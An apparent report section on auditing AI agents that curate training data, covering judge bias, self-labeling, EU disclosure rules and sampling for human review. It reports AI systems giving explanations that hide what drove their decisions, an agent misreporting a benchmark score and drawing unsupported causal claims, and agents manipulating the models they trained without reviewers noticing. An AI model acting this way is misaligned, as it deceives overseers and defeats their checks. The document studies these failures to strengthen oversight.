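An agent's notes may explain a decision without including what actually changed it, because a language model produces explanations in the same way as any other text.

In *The Silent Judge* (2025), language-model judges chose between pairs of answers with false labels, then chose again after the labels were swapped. The judges favored answers labeled as new (2025) over those labeled as old (1950). On one of the two datasets, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%. The judges also preferred answers labeled as human to those labeled as coming from a language model. The judges never mentioned the labels in their explanations.

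A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), found that such labels influenced every judge it tested. Open models such as Gemma and Qwen occasionally acknowledged the labels. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini did so less often, though they were at least as biased. These experiments show that a model can give a sensible explanation for a decision that depended on something else. They used simple comparisons with planted labels, so they do not show how often a curating agent leaves out its real reasons.

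Kang and colleagues' logs also show a different weakness, an agent explaining what may have been noise. In the session where it misreported a score on MMMU, a test of exam questions, the agent replaced 400 book-cover questions with 400 examples from TextVQA, and the MMMU score fell from 34.7 to 28.7. The agent first attributed the drop to the loss of the book-cover questions, then two rounds later to the added TextVQA examples. It then removed 200 book-cover questions, and when the MMMU score rose to 35.6, it wrote that this confirmed the new explanation. But it had left the TextVQA examples unchanged, so the result could not show what effect they had.

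The same note began with the claim that three earlier changes had all "crashed" the MMMU score, although by the note's own figures one of them had only lowered it from 34.7 to 34.1. The score may simply be unstable. In another session, it fell from 35.3 to 26.7 when the agent increased the number of examples from 8,000 to 9,000 without changing their proportions.

An auditor can use an agent's notes on its decisions as leads. If the agent says it removed examples because their answers were garbled, the auditor can look at those examples. The auditor can also test a stated reason by changing only the feature the agent mentions and seeing whether the agent makes the same choice.

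### Who labels the agent's work

Claude Opus 4.7 assigned the labels behind Curation-Bench's figures for "grounded" and "shallow" rounds. The same model was used in the main Claude Code sessions, so it labeled its own work as well as other agents' work. Kang and colleagues disclose this, publish the labeling criteria and call the labels "diagnostic annotations" rather than established facts.

Self-preference could have made Claude Code look better than Codex. It is less of a concern in the main comparison of scaffolds, where Claude Code did all the work. The wording of the criteria is a bigger problem there, because published literature counts as evidence that a round is grounded. The most successful scaffold required the agent to cite a published method every time, so its score of 100% for grounded rounds shows that the agent followed instructions, but not that the cited method was a good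 reason for the change.

Readers can check some labels against the Claude Code session that Kang and colleagues printed in full. In round 7, the agent raised the number of COCO examples again after an increase in round 6 had improved the score. The criteria give "This helped, so add more" as an example of a shallow change, yet Claude did not label round 7 as shallow. Another reader with access to the agent's notes might agree with Claude, but a second opinion would help in cases like this.

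An independent check would need at least two people to label a random sample of rounds separately, without knowing which agent did the work, which scaffold it had or how the round scored. This would mean removing fields that reveal the scaffold, such as the citation of a recipe card. The labelers would also need the scripts and logs, because a small change can sound ambitious in the notes. They would not need to judge whether a round improved the score, since software can check that.

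The researchers could then report how often the people agreed with each other and with Claude. If Claude agreed with them on 80 of 100 rounds, the true agreement rate would probably lie between about 72% and 88%. Models from other families could label the remaining rounds, but they might make some of the same mistakes as Claude.

### What the EU's public summary would reveal

Most outsiders never see records of this kind. According to the survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), developers often keep their training data and methods partly secret for business reasons. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must contain.

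The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Developers must identify the model and report the amount of each type of data as one of three very broad ranges. They must name large public datasets and describe other sources more generally. They must also list the web domains that supplied the most content, which for large companies means the top 10% of domains. Finally, they must describe how they handle copyright restrictions and illegal content.

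A developer that trained on text written by a model must name that model in the summary if it is a general-purpose model already on the EU market, and must otherwise describe it. A company that used Kulikov and colleagues' questions would therefore have to disclose that Kimi wrote them, but it would not have to publish the prompts, the acceptance rule or the number of rejected questions.

An agent that only selected existing examples would probably not appear in the summary, because this requirement concerns models that generate training data. Readers might learn that a developer had used LLaVA-665K, but not that an agent had kept only 10,000 of the dataset's conversations.

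The European Commission left out these details deliberately. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and the Commission wanted to keep "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential. The template does not require the exact mix of sources either. The EU's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether a particular work was in the training data. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

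Early compliance was poor. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five published summaries as of January 12, 2026, none from a major provider. The AI Office could not yet enforce the requirement. Enforcement was due to start on August 2, 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

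Outsiders can also try to reconstruct a dataset's history. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) automates this with three language-model agents. One finds references to sources in a dataset's documentation, another visits and summarizes those sources, and the third works out which dataset came from which. This can expose a chain of borrowed data that no single page describes. But the agents rely on written documentation, so they cannot recover undocumented filtering decisions.

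### Sampling for human review

Kang and colleagues recommend treating an agent's dataset as a candidate that people or software should review before use. Few developers can afford to have people read all of it, but a random sample can answer some questions cheaply. If a share p of the examples is faulty, the chance that a sample of n examples contains at least one faulty example is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

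With 1% faulty examples and a sample of 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Faulty share | Chance of at least one in 10 | Chance of at least one in 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The reliability of an audit depends heavily on how many examples people read and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. A sample of 300 works about as well for ten million examples as for 10,000. In Curation-Bench's rewriting scaffold, the agent was instructed to look at five to ten rewritten examples before training. Reading ten is enough to notice that a rewrite has gone wrong nearly everywhere, but a fault in 1% of examples would be missed nine times out of ten.

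A dataset can contain faults even if a sample of it has none. If reviewers find no faults in 300 examples, they can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 1%. If they find three, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Both statements assume that reviewers recognize every fault they see. If they recognize only half, and the true fault rate is 1%, their chance of finding at least one fault in 300 examples falls from 95% to 78%.

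Good records help reviewers catch rare faults without reading more examples. Suppose an agent used ten rewriting prompts, and one of them produced 1% of the dataset, with wrong answers in 10% of its examples. A simple random sample of 300 examples has a 26% chance of including at least one of those wrong answers. If reviewers instead read 30 examples from each prompt, the chance is 96%. They then have to weight each prompt's results by its share of the dataset to estimate the overall fault rate. Reviewers can sample this way only if the record shows which prompt produced each example.

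Someone other than the agent should draw the sample for review, because an agent that picks its own examples may pick the best ones. Reviewers should also read some of the rejected examples, because they can't tell from the kept ones whether a filter has discarded good text written in a dialect. In Curation-Bench, an auditor can find the rejects by comparing the manifest with the pool, but drafts that an agent writes and discards can be reviewed only if the agent saves them.

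### What inspection can miss

Some faults can't be seen in any single example. Every conversation in a dataset may be good, but too few may be about medicine, or nearly all the answers may be in the same style. Reviewers can find such faults only by comparing the whole dataset with the pool it came from or with its intended use. Even reading every example wouldn't reveal the hidden traits that a model can pick up through subliminal learning.

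Other examples are too long or too specialized to review quickly. A trajectory may run to hundreds of steps and contain a mistake in a calculation near the beginning. Reviewing 300 short examples at five minutes each takes 25 hours, while reviewing the same number of long trajectories could take months and require people who know the subject.

Records also have gaps because they include only what the harness could observe. *RSI Control* (Zhou and Sehwag, 2026) found that agents in its experiments could manipulate the models they helped train, and that the language models reviewing the agents' work did not always detect it.
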